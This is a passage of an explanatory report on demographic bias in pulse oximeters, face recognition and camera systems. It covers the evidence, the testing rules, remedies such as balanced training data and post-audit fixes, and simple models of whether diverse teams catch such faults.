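Chang and colleagues (2024) tested four newer models that had learned from large amounts of untranscribed speech, and all of them made more errors on African American Vernacular English than on mainstream American English. Error rates rose when speakers used more of the dialect's distinctive sounds and grammar. These were research models, so the gap may be a different size in current phones and voice assistants.

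### How a pulse oximeter misreads dark skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. A healthy person usually reads about 95% or more. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, and somewhat less infrared light. Skin and bone also absorb light, but they do so steadily, while each heartbeat sends a pulse of arterial blood into the finger. The device therefore divides the pulsing part of each signal by the steady part and compares the two colours:

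R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

When blood oxygen falls, R rises. To work out how to convert R into an oxygen percentage, manufacturers lower the oxygen of healthy volunteers and take samples of their blood. A common textbook approximation of the percentage is 110 − 25R.

Experiments on live pigs, reported in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, indicate that melanin, the pigment in skin, doesn't completely cancel out of this formula. In principle it should, because it doesn't pulse and so ought to weaken the pulsing and steady parts of a signal in the same proportion. But as oxygen fell, both the absorption of red light and the device's output changed less in pigmented skin.

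A small loss of this kind makes a sick patient look healthier. If pigment lowers R by 10%, then for a patient whose true saturation is 97%, R drops from 0.52 to 0.47 and the device reads about 98%. For a patient at 88%, R drops from 0.88 to 0.79 and the device reads about 90%. The overestimate is 1.3 percentage points in the healthy patient and 2.2 in the sick one. Clinical studies have also found that the overestimate grows as oxygen declines.

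### Forty years of warnings

Most people first heard of the fault through doctors at the University of Michigan. Salem Reporter wrote that their hospital took in Black patients from overflowing hospitals in Detroit during the Covid pandemic, and that the lung specialist Michael Sjoding saw that the oximeter sometimes gave a higher oxygen reading than a test of arterial blood. He had also read an essay on the subject in the Boston Review by Amy Moran-Thomas, an anthropologist at MIT. Sjoding and his colleagues then compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in hospital records.

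Sjoding's team looked at patients whose oximeters read between 92% and 96%, which seems tolerable. Blood tests showed dangerously low saturation, below 88%, in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients, as summarized in *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors. "These results really surprised all of us," Sjoding said in Malcom's *Racially Biased Oxygen Readings Could Be Putting Patients at Risk*. A later study of American veterans' hospitals, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, found the same kind of gap on general wards.

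The first reports that pulse oximeters had problems on darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Sulaiman (2026), in *The pulse oximeter problem*, dates the first documentation to the 1990s and says that medicine then largely forgot it. A laboratory study measured the effect again in 2005, and by 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew enough to recommend that manufacturers include some darker-skinned volunteers in their tests. Hospitals had been using the devices since the 1980s, so specialists found the fault within roughly a decade of commercial sale, but most doctors learned of it 30 years later.

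There appears to be no record of who designed the devices, so nobody can say whether a more representative team would have done better. But the background of one researcher who investigated them influenced which problem she worked on. Valeria Valbuena, a surgical resident at Michigan who later led studies of the problem, said in Malcom's *Biased tech could determine who gets life saving therapy* that she had never before seen so many intensive care patients who looked like her, and the experience strengthened her interest in research on disparities. The finding itself came from patient records, and Sjoding told Vinson, in *U-M research uncovers bias in medical devices, driving FDA action*, that the original study would have been impossible without the university's investment in rapid access to them.

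### Small errors and missed patients

The largest recent trial measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas earlier studies had mostly relied on recorded race or colour charts. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), Martin, Doidge and colleagues tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had lent to Covid patients at home. They put the devices on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units and compared 11,018 readings with blood samples taken at the same time.

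At the same true saturation, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. But patients at home were told to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and some patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower still got a reading above 94%. Across the five models, this happened to 1.2% to 26.9% of such patients with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% of those with dark skin. The rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate for light skin.

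A small shift can do this because many sick patients have readings close to the cut-off. Suppose that for patients at 92%, a device's readings on light skin average 90.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 4% of those readings will exceed 94%. If dark skin raises every reading by 1.5 points, about 16% will, so the device will miss about four times the share of dark-skinned patients.

Darker-skinned patients also had fewer false alarms, and Martin and colleagues reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. All five models read too low when oxygen was high, so at those levels the upward shift made readings on dark skin slightly more accurate. A healthy, dark-skinned engineer on the product team who tried the device on herself would have seen a normal reading, possibly a more accurate one than her white colleague's. To find the fault, she would have needed to compare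 the device's reading with a blood test while her oxygen was low.

The device also mattered. The worst model missed low oxygen in 26.9% of cases on light skin, compared with 7.6% on dark skin for the best model. However, models that miss few patients tend to read low for everyone, so they raise more false alarms. Martin and colleagues also caution that their patients were critically ill. Poor circulation worsens the effect of skin tone, so the gap could be smaller among people at home.

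The team behind their paper is better documented than the team in any of the product cases. A patient adviser with lived experience helped design the study and is one of the paper's authors. Two public representatives joined the study's management meetings, and community groups advised on how to approach patients and families about a study of skin tone. That work concerned recruitment and communication, and the paper does not measure whether it changed the results.

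Researchers have since examined other uses of pulse oximeters, such as diagnosing sleep apnea. Sleep clinics often count a pause in breathing only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes a study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham in which this method picked up about 20% fewer of the pauses visible in airflow for Black participants than for white ones. An oximeter that understates changes in oxygen would produce that result, though real differences in how far oxygen fell could contribute.

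The evidence that the misreading harms patients is weaker than the evidence that it happens. A 2024 review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that missed low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but that studies of its consequences were too few and too different to settle whether and how the consequences vary by race. Those studies did find, fairly consistently, that patients with missed low oxygen did worse than others. The economist and physician Marcella Alsan has since linked the bias to Black patients receiving less follow-up care, as Stanford REAP's *How a Biased Medical Device Is Widening the Racial Health Gap* describes.

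### The American rules on testing

The FDA's 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters recommended testing on at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the volunteers if that was more. Most manufacturers gave no public sign of following it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. According to Sleep Review, only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance. These figures are a better measure of disclosure than of testing, because a manufacturer could have tested on dark skin without mentioning it in the summary.

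Two dark-skinned volunteers would have revealed little anyway, because of how the standard scores accuracy. The score is the square root of the average squared difference between each person's readings and their blood test. Suppose a device has a random error of 2 points on all skin and also reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin. With ten light-skinned volunteers it scores 2.0. If two of the ten have dark skin, it scores 2.1, so the fault barely affects the result. Martin and colleagues found that this score was insensitive to skin tone in practice too. The international standard, which is now being revised, relies on this score alone and requires only ten people, with no particular range of skin tones.

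FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft to replace the 2013 guidance, would be a large improvement. It recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 paired measurements, with saturation lowered as far as 70%. Testers would sort volunteers by skin tone into three groups on the Monk scale, each with at least a quarter of the total. At least half of the darkest group would also have to measure as very dark on an instrument. Manufacturers would then report whether accuracy differed by skin tone, a comparison that the old score did not require.

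The draft has gaps. It would accept a difference of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones. Martin and colleagues observed differences up to about that size in devices that missed several times as many dark-skinned patients as light-skinned ones, and they suggest that stricter limits may be needed. The draft also excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, which, according to Healthcare Dive, include many of those in pharmacies and online shops. Like the 2013 document, it would only make recommendations.

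The FDA's draft guidance isn't in force either. In October 2026 the agency put the final version among its second-tier priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Its list of announcements, *CDRH New* (FDA, 2026), showed no final version by November 25. The 2013 recommendations therefore appear to stand, almost six years after the Michigan study. Undark (2025) reported that when the draft came out, some researchers in the field worried they would lose their funding because of the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes.

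Some manufacturers have already acted. In July 2026, Philips won FDA clearance for a blood-oxygen sensor that it advertises as accurate to 1.6% across diverse skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). Medtronic describes a new processor as more consistent across skin tones. The Philips figure is good, but it uses the same averaged score that hid the problem before. A hospital choosing a sensor would learn more from the share of low-oxygen patients that the sensor misses in each skin-tone group.

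### Which faults a team member could have caught

These cases support the narrow form of the claim for faults that are visible and frequent. The webcam and the face-tracking software both failed in this way, and an affected person noticed within minutes, without needing statistics. These people were customers, or developers working with somebody else's software, but there is no obvious reason an employee in the same position would have been slower.

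Measurement was necessary where the fault was hidden or infrequent. Patients cannot feel the difference between a true blood oxygen level of 88% and a displayed 92%. False matches in face recognition also had to be measured. In such cases, affected people and their doctors could contribute a reason to suspect a gap and the will to look for it. Speech recognition was an intermediate case, because users saw the errors themselves but only a comparison could show that some groups got more of them than others.

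People noticed the faults in film and oximeters long before anyone fixed them, which is a difficulty for both sides of the debate. A representative team would have helped only if its members could get the fault scheduled for repair, and testing by group would have helped only if a poor result could stop a release.

The larger weakness of these cases is that faults caught before release seldom become public. The cases therefore can't show how often team members catch faults, and they make outside customers look like the usual discoverers. Faults that make a striking video are also more likely to become public than those that take a blood test to detect. Companies' internal bug reports would include the faults caught before release, and they typically record who filed each report and when. Counting those reports and comparing the counts with the make-up of each team would give better evidence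 than collecting more famous failures.

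## What produced the gaps and what reduced them

Outsiders can rarely find out directly why a commercial face recognition system makes more errors on one group, because companies seldom publish their training images and almost never describe their teams. Researchers have therefore compared algorithms from different countries and compared the same product before and after a change. They have also trained their own models, which lets them change the training images and keep everything else the same.

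### Western and East Asian algorithms

*An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) compared 13 algorithms that research groups had entered in a 2006 US government test, grouping them by where their developers worked. It combined the scores of the eight from France, Germany and the United States into one Western algorithm, and those of the five from China, Japan and Korea into one East Asian algorithm. At the strict thresholds that most security systems need, the Western algorithm was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian algorithm on East Asian faces.

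A second experiment used 80 pairs of photographs, chosen so that the two races did not differ in age or sex, and averaged accuracy over all thresholds. This time both algorithms were more accurate on white faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western algorithm.

The title refers to the well-known psychological finding that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately. Phillips and colleagues tested 26 students on the same 80 pairs. The white students did substantially better on white faces, and the East Asian students did slightly better on East Asian ones. This is a modest argument for representation among testers. If software confuses two East Asian strangers, a white engineer checking the result may also find them hard to tell apart. But an engineer could look for longer than the two seconds the students had for each pair.

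Grother and colleagues saw a similar pattern in newer software. Some Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. The researchers' examples from East Asia include Hikvision, Dahua, Yitu and Tencent, as well as Toshiba, which is Japanese. This counts against the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart, because every developer would then have had the same difficulty.

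### What a developer's country can't show

Representation is only one possible explanation for these results. Chinese companies presumably employ mostly Chinese engineers, but they probably also have more photographs of Chinese people, more Chinese customers and more Chinese faces in their own tests.

Grother and colleagues use a developer's location as a proxy for the racial mix of its training images, and they did not try to establish the cause of any gap. Phillips and colleagues couldn't inspect the training images either, because the developers had submitted only finished programs. All the developers had taken part in an earlier competition, which supplied a set of faces that was 70% white and 22% East Asian. Phillips and colleagues suggest that all the algorithms had therefore learned from many white faces, while the East Asian developers may have added more East Asian faces of their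 own. This would explain the results of the second experiment, but they call the explanation tentative.

The possible causes lead to different predictions. If training images matter most, the same engineers should be able to change the gap by changing the images, and a Western company with enough photographs from China should do as well on Chinese faces as a Chinese company. If the team's make-up has its own effect, companies with the same images but different staff should have different gaps. If customers determine which faces the software works well on, a Chinese company that starts selling to African airports should improve on African faces, whoever works for it. If developers mainly tune their software to the tests they run, gaps should shrink for the groups that those tests report separately and remain for other groups.

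These causes can also act through each other. A Chinese engineer may notice that the company needs more photographs of Chinese people, so the team's makeup affects the product through the data. Comparing countries can't distinguish this from a company simply buying the photographs that were easiest to get.

Researchers have mostly tested the prediction about images, probably because retraining a model is easier than finding an employer willing to vary the makeup of its teams. Bo Cowgill's randomised experiment is a rare exception because it compared the effect of training data with that of the programmer's identity.

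### How missing faces become false matches

A face recognition model turns a photograph into numbers that work like a position on a map. During training, developers adjust the model until photographs of the same person sit close together and photographs of different people sit far apart. If the training set contains many white people and few Africans, the model learns many details that distinguish white people from each other and fewer that distinguish Africans. Photographs of different Africans then sit closer together, so their similarity scores are higher. NIST says that such a shift in scores raises false positives even when the photographs are good, and that under-representation in training can cause it.

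A small difference in similarity scores between two groups can produce a large gap in false matches when the same threshold applies to everyone. Suppose the scores between strangers follow a bell curve, and one group's curve sits half a standard deviation higher than the other's. A threshold that falsely matches 1 in 1,000 pairs in the lower group will falsely match about 5 in 1,000 in the higher one. A stricter threshold reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between them. If it falsely matches 1 in 100,000 pairs in the lower group, it will falsely match about 8 in 100,000 in the higher one.

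A separate threshold for each group could even out the false positives, but the system would have to know or guess the race of every person it scanned. Grother and colleagues considered and rejected thresholds that vary from user to user.

Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, tested what happens when a group is missing from the training images. They trained one network on 1.2 million photographs of 28,000 people, divided equally among African, Asian, white and Indian faces. They then trained four more copies, leaving out a different group each time. The table shows how often each version was wrong about whether two photographs showed the same person.

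| Training images | African | Asian | White | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 7.1% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| No African faces | 19.8% | 7.7% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| No Asian faces | 7.7% | 16.0% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| No white faces | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| No Indian faces | 8.0% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 9.8% |

Leaving a group out of the training images multiplied its errors by 1.6 to 2.8, while errors for the other groups rose by at most about one percentage point. The same researchers built all five versions with the same design, so the team can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that training images matter, though the test is extreme because commercial training sets are more likely to underrepresent a group than to omit it.

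The first row is less encouraging because, even with equal numbers of faces from every group, the model still made about 1.6 times as many errors on African faces as on white ones.

### Balancing the images

More recent experiments also find that balanced training images reduce the gap but don't remove it. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) set one match threshold for everyone, at which a model falsely matched 1 in 1,000 pairs of white strangers. They then counted the false matches per 1,000 pairs in each of the other groups.

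| Training images | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, unbalanced set | 8.8 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Smaller, balanced set | 6.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Balanced training data was associated with a much smaller gap for Asian people, but most of the gap for Africans remained. The two training sets also differ in size and origin, so balance may not explain all of the improvement. Bultygov and colleagues doubt that balancing is the best remedy, because balanced sets are usually small, which makes a model less accurate overall, and they take a lot of work to collect and label.

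Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) also compared unbalanced and balanced training in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They scored how unequally false matches fell on the groups, from 0 if every group had the same rate to 1 if a single group had all the false matches. On one set of test photographs, the score was 0.82 after unbalanced training and 0.44 after balanced training. On another, it was 0.64 after both.

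The result that showed no change is weaker than it looks. All the scores Linghu and colleagues report for that test set are multiples of a small step, and the size of the step implies that each model made only about 11 false matches in total. With so few, chance could have hidden an improvement. The same calculation suggests about 60 false matches for the test set that did show an improvement. Overall, these experiments suggest that balance often helps, though the effect varies by group and by test.

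Developers can also generate faces by computer, which makes it easy to include equal numbers from each racial group. *SynthFaces* (2026) describes one such balanced set. Averaged over five tests, models trained on it missed true matches about 1.10 times as often in the worst-served racial group as in the best-served one, compared with 1.53 times for models trained on an earlier synthetic set. However, overall accuracy was lower, and the comparison covers only missed matches, where the gaps were smaller to begin with. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic training sets, found that models did better on white faces whichever set they were trained on.

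Balance may fall short partly because of the categories used. A dataset can contain equal numbers of "African" and "Asian" faces even if nearly all the African faces come from two countries. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that sorting people into a few ethnic categories may produce a less fair model than treating ethnicity as a matter of degree. Representation could improve the data if a team member who knows the populations concerned noticed poorly chosen categories, but none of these experiments tested this.

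Other remedies don't change the training images. Bultygov and colleagues found that face recognition models place faces from the groups with more false matches in crowded areas, close to many other faces, so they lowered the similarity score of a pair when both faces were in crowded areas. In their strongest model, this cut the false match rate for Africans from 6.7 times the white rate to 1.7 times, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. In another model it overcorrected, cutting the rate for Asian people to less than half the white rate. The method needs no racial label for the person being scanned, but it needs a reference set of faces to measure crowding, and balancing that set by race and sex produced most of the improvement.

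Linghu and colleagues instead changed the training procedure to give the most weight to telling apart the most similar strangers within each ethnic group. Combined with a larger network and balanced images, this lowered their inequality score from 0.64 to 0.34 on the test set that had more false matches. Engineers of any background therefore have several ways to shrink a gap once they have decided to work on it.

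### What poor exposure does

Training explains why software confuses strangers. Poor photographs are more likely to explain why it fails to recognise the same person twice.

A camera normally uses one exposure for a whole picture. If that exposure is set for a bright wall or a light-skinned companion, dark skin reflects too little light to record much detail, and more of the recorded signal is random noise. Two photographs of the same person then look less alike, and their similarity score may fall below the threshold for a match. NIST lists under-exposure of dark skin as a cause of false negatives, along with over-exposure of fair skin and cameras that don't adjust for very tall or very short people. This fits its finding that people born in Africa had more false negatives in hurried border photographs, while Black Americans did not in carefully lit mugshots.

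*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) measured how bright the skin appeared in photographs of Americans. The average was 139 for Black men and 188 for white men, and slightly higher for women in both groups. Many pairs of photographs of Black people counted as under-exposed, and very few as over-exposed. But the study defined under-exposure relative to the whole collection, so the measure mixes the photographer's error with the sitter's skin colour, and a well-exposed photograph of a very dark-skinned man could count as under-exposed.

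*Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) gives a better idea of how much lighting matters. It compared the similarity scores of white and Black women, first for photographs in general and then for photographs with similar patterns of brightness across the face. Matching on brightness reduced the distance between the two groups' scores by 36% to 58%, depending on which photographs the comparison included. Lighting therefore seems to account for a good part of the difference, but not all.

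Some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with skin colour. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) points out that comparisons of Black and white Americans also reflect differences in face shape and hairstyle. A developer who assumes that skin tone is the only cause might improve the camera without reducing false matches.

### Tests that hide the gap

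A developer's test can fail to show a large gap between groups. The obvious cause is reporting one average for everyone, but some tests that separate the groups can also mislead.

One widely used academic test gives each racial group its own best threshold before comparing accuracy, the kind of practice that Grother and colleagues criticised. On this test, one model in Bultygov and colleagues' study was more accurate on Asian faces (99.5%) than on those of any other group, including white people (98.5%). With a single threshold for all groups, it falsely matched pairs of Asian strangers 7.7 times as often as pairs of white strangers. A company that relied on the first test could have concluded in good faith that its software worked best for Asian people. Linghu and colleagues report such figures only so that others can compare results, and they strongly discourage using them in future work.

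Measured accuracy also depends on how a test pairs strangers. *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, 2011) found that accuracy changed substantially with the race of the people in the non-matching pairs. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates were more than ten times higher when both people shared a sex, an age group and a country of birth than when the pairs were random. Pairing similar people makes the test harder but also more realistic, because an impostor with a stolen passport would probably choose one belonging to somebody similar.

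The people who design the test make each of these choices. A more representative team might choose differently, but a team of any racial makeup would find the gap if it followed NIST's method and could miss it if it relied on the academic test.

### What happened after the first audit

*Gender Shades* made it possible to track changes in the same products. The researchers sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces whose sex each system got wrong.

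| System | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Lighter men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three audited companies had released new versions, IBM about two months after receiving the results and the others after about six months. The new versions improved most for darker-skinned women and did not get worse for any group. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos performed much as the audited companies had before the audit, which suggests that the improvement was not just an industry-wide trend. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might also have improved from a worse start, and two companies are a small comparison group.

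The audited companies may also have improved more on this test than in ordinary use. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the paper described how to assemble a similar set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found, but it counted only answers for which the software's confidence was at least 99%.

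In their statements, the companies mostly credited better data. Outsiders can't check this, since the companies published neither the new training images nor the changes to their algorithms. Microsoft also mentioned diversity in hiring as part of the answer, but hiring is unlikely to have done much in six months at a company of that size. The existing engineers, or people much like them, probably fixed most of the fault after somebody showed it to them and to the press.

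This is good evidence that correcting the fault did not require a different team, but weaker evidence about whether finding it did. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had been selling these products with error rates above 20% for darker-skinned women, and the person who exposed this was a dark-skinned woman who had experienced similar failures herself. She worked outside the companies, so her contribution is at least as much an argument for outside audits as for representation within a team.

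Kairos further complicates the argument, because representation at the top was evidently not enough to prevent the fault there. Its founder responded publicly to the first audit and described a personal connection to the issue as a minority founder in face recognition. That August, the company's software still got the sex of more than one in five darker-skinned women wrong. However, a founder may be far from the testing, and there is no record of who the engineers were.

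Measuring gaps without publicizing them may have done less to reduce them. NIST had been giving developers figures on demographic gaps since 2017. Grother and colleagues thought that some developers might have acted on these figures, but that NIST's tests mainly gave developers an incentive to reduce false negatives overall. They planned to change how they reported results to encourage developers to equalize false positive rates.

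### Google's Real Tone

The re-test involved outside auditors and new data. Google also brought in outside experts to help develop Real Tone, a set of changes introduced with the Pixel 6 phone in 2021. Google attributes racial bias in cameras to how they were developed and tested. Florian Koenigsberger, who led Google's work on image equity, referred to "communities of color like mine", so at least one person responsible for the project belonged to an affected group.

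According to an advertising award entry on Love the Work, Google recruited photographers, cinematographers and colourists known for their pictures of people of colour. They worked with Google's product and engineering staff to test the camera and the Google Photos editor in difficult lighting. According to another entry on the site, the project filled a gap in the data with thousands of portraits.

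TechSpot's *Google introduces Real Tone to fight bias in camera tech* says that Google added more portraits of people of colour to the training images and adjusted exposure and colour balance. Google's *Real Tone* also describes a correction for stray light, which can make dark skin look washed out, and says that the company "significantly cut down" blur in night portraits of people with darker skin.

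These are plausible remedies for the exposure problems that researchers have measured, and the experts could probably see faults that an ordinary test would miss. Judging whether a portrait shows someone's complexion well is partly subjective, and people who have spent their careers photographing dark skin should be good at it. But the evidence for Real Tone comes from the company's own marketing pages and award entries, which don't give error rates by skin tone before and after the change.

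Even a large measured improvement would leave the cause uncertain, because Google changed the experts it worked with, the training images, the software and the phone's processor at about the same time. A useful test would show people portraits of the same sitters from the old camera, from a camera with only the new training images, and from one with the new images that the experts had also helped to tune. If the viewers didn't know which camera took each portrait, their preferences between the last two would show what the experts had added.

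### A known gap in the UK police database

For the Police National Database, the authorities measured the gap, found a way to reduce it and then reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reconstructs what happened from police documents.

There had been warning signs for some time. The database got a new search algorithm in 2021. The Home Office tested it the next year and found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

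The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which substantially reduced the gap but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. At the current 25,000 police searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a potential match instead of 14,000. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and one document said that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the decision the month after making it.

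The forces' objection had some merit, because a missed match can let a violent offender go free, and the higher threshold lowered the number of leads on suspects of every race. But the figures count all potential matches, including wrong ones. In the laboratory's later tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of white people found by only 7.4 percentage points, from 98.7% to 91.3%. If police images were as clear as the laboratory's, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. Images from shop cameras are often worse, so true matches score lower and the police probably lost more of them than the tests suggest. To judge the decision, the police would have needed to count how many of the lost leads had been correct, and how many people of each race they had wrongly investigated.

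By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had not heard about the problem until that month. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for urgent clarity.

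As with colour film and oximeters, knowing about the gap was not enough to correct it. If a Black engineer at the software company had discovered and reported the false matches in 2021, the police would still have had to choose between fewer errors and more leads. Representation might have mattered more among the people who made that choice, but there is no public record of who they were or whether anyone objected.

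The intended long-term fix is a better algorithm, which can reduce false matches without losing so many true ones. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the replacement, from the French company Idemia, can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. In 2019, Grother and colleagues had named Idemia among the developers whose search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. They tested an earlier version of the software on American mugshots, but their result was public two years before the British database was updated in 2021.

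The Home Office expected the new algorithm to enter service in 2026. The police will still be able to change its settings nationally as a matter of operational policy, so they could again accept a larger gap to get more leads.

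## The theory of why a mixed team might find more faults

Engineers of any background can shrink a gap once they know about it, as the second test of the *Gender Shades* companies suggests. Representation would therefore help most while a fault is still unknown. How much it helps depends on whether the team includes someone from the affected group, whether that person notices the fault, and what the others do when they hear about it.

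### When a team member would see the fault

In a simple illustrative model, a company hires people independently, and a share q of its hires belong to the affected group. A team of n people then has at least one member from the group with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a team of eight, this is about 67% if the group makes up 13% of hires, roughly the Black share of the US population. It is about 22% if the group makes up 3% of hires, slightly more than the Black share of Google's workforce in AI Now's report. To have a 90% chance of including someone from the group, a team would need 17 people at a share of 13%, or 76 at 3%.

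The member also has to run into the fault. If it appears in a share p of attempts, someone who makes k attempts sees it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A fault that appears in a third of attempts has a 98% chance of appearing within ten attempts, which might take a few minutes. A fault that appears in one in 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing within 100 attempts, and a tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

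The table combines the two calculations to give the chance that at least one person on a team of eight belongs to the affected group and sees the fault.

| Group's share of hires | Fault in 1 of 3 attempts, 10 attempts each | Fault in 1 of 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 66% | 9% |
| 3% | 21% | 2% |

Increasing the group's share of hires from 3% to 13% raises the chance of catching the frequent fault by 45 percentage points. It raises the chance of catching the rare fault by only 7 points, and about nine teams in ten still miss it. One outside tester from the group could find the frequent fault in an afternoon, and thirty making 100 attempts each would have a 95% chance of finding the rare one. The advantage of a colleague from the group is that nobody has to think of running the test.

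The model treats every attempt as independent, so it overestimates the chance of finding faults that affect particular people. Suppose a system always fails for one dark-skinned person in 20 and never for the rest. One dark-skinned engineer would have a 95% chance of never seeing the fault, even after years of use. It would take 59 dark-skinned people to have a 95% chance of including someone affected.

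Noticing a failure is also easier than showing that a product fails more often for one group than another. If a product fails in 2 of 1,000 attempts for one group and 1 of 1,000 for another, a test needs about 23,500 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, by the usual formula for comparing two rates. If the failure rates are 33% and 5%, fewer than 30 attempts per group are enough.

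Having a member of the affected group on the team is therefore likely to reveal a fault only if the fault affects many people in that group and happens often and visibly, as the webcam's did. Finding rare faults or small differences in performance between groups requires large tests, whoever is on the team.

### How different mistakes cancel

The detection model applies only to the narrow form of the claim. The strong form depends mainly on team members' errors being less correlated, and the resulting gain is easy to calculate when the team averages their estimates.

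Suppose two engineers each estimate a quantity, such as how long a battery will last. Each is right on average, with an error variance (average squared error) of s², and their errors have a correlation of c. If the team takes the average of the two estimates, its error variance is

(s² + s² + 2cs²) ÷ 4 = s²(1 + c) ÷ 2

If c is 0.8, the variance is 0.9s², 10% lower than for either engineer alone. If c is 0.5, it is 0.75s², 25% lower. The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by less, about 5% and 13%.

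Adding more people who think alike doesn't make up for a team's lack of variety. If n people are equally accurate, the error variance of their average estimate is s²(1 + (n − 1)c) ÷ n, where s² is each person's error variance and c is the correlation between any two people's errors. This approaches cs² as the team grows. Two people with a correlation of 0.5 therefore have a lower error variance (0.75s²) than a thousand people with a correlation of 0.8 (just over 0.8s²).

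Less correlated errors can make up for some lack of skill. If an engineer plans to average her estimate with a colleague's, she could choose someone as accurate as she is whose errors correlate with hers at 0.8, or someone less accurate whose errors correlate with hers at 0.5. The second colleague is the better choice as long as his typical error is less than about 19% larger than hers. But averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If both engineers rely on the same misleading battery test, their average will be as misleading as the test.

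A related identity holds for any set of estimates, whatever their correlation:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the estimates

The spread is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 90 and 106, their squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. The group's average is 98 and the spread is 64, so the group's squared error is 68 − 64 = 4. Since the spread can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error.

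Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, explains that the identity does not justify maximizing disagreement, because changing the estimates changes both the average individual error and the spread. If the person who guessed 90 had guessed 80 instead, the spread would have risen from 64 to 169, but the average individual error would have risen from 68 to 218. The group's squared error would then have been 49, higher than its better member's 36. In Romaniega's own example, the spread more than triples and the group's squared error grows more than fortyfold. Making individuals more accurate lowers the group's maximum possible error, but increasing the spread does not guarantee this.

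The identity also requires squared error and a simple average, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. They trace it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. They study sets of machine-learning models that make a joint prediction, and caution that the analogy with human committees has limits. They find that when answers are simply right or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on what the right answers are. They conclude that designers should balance disagreement against individual accuracy instead of maximising disagreement.

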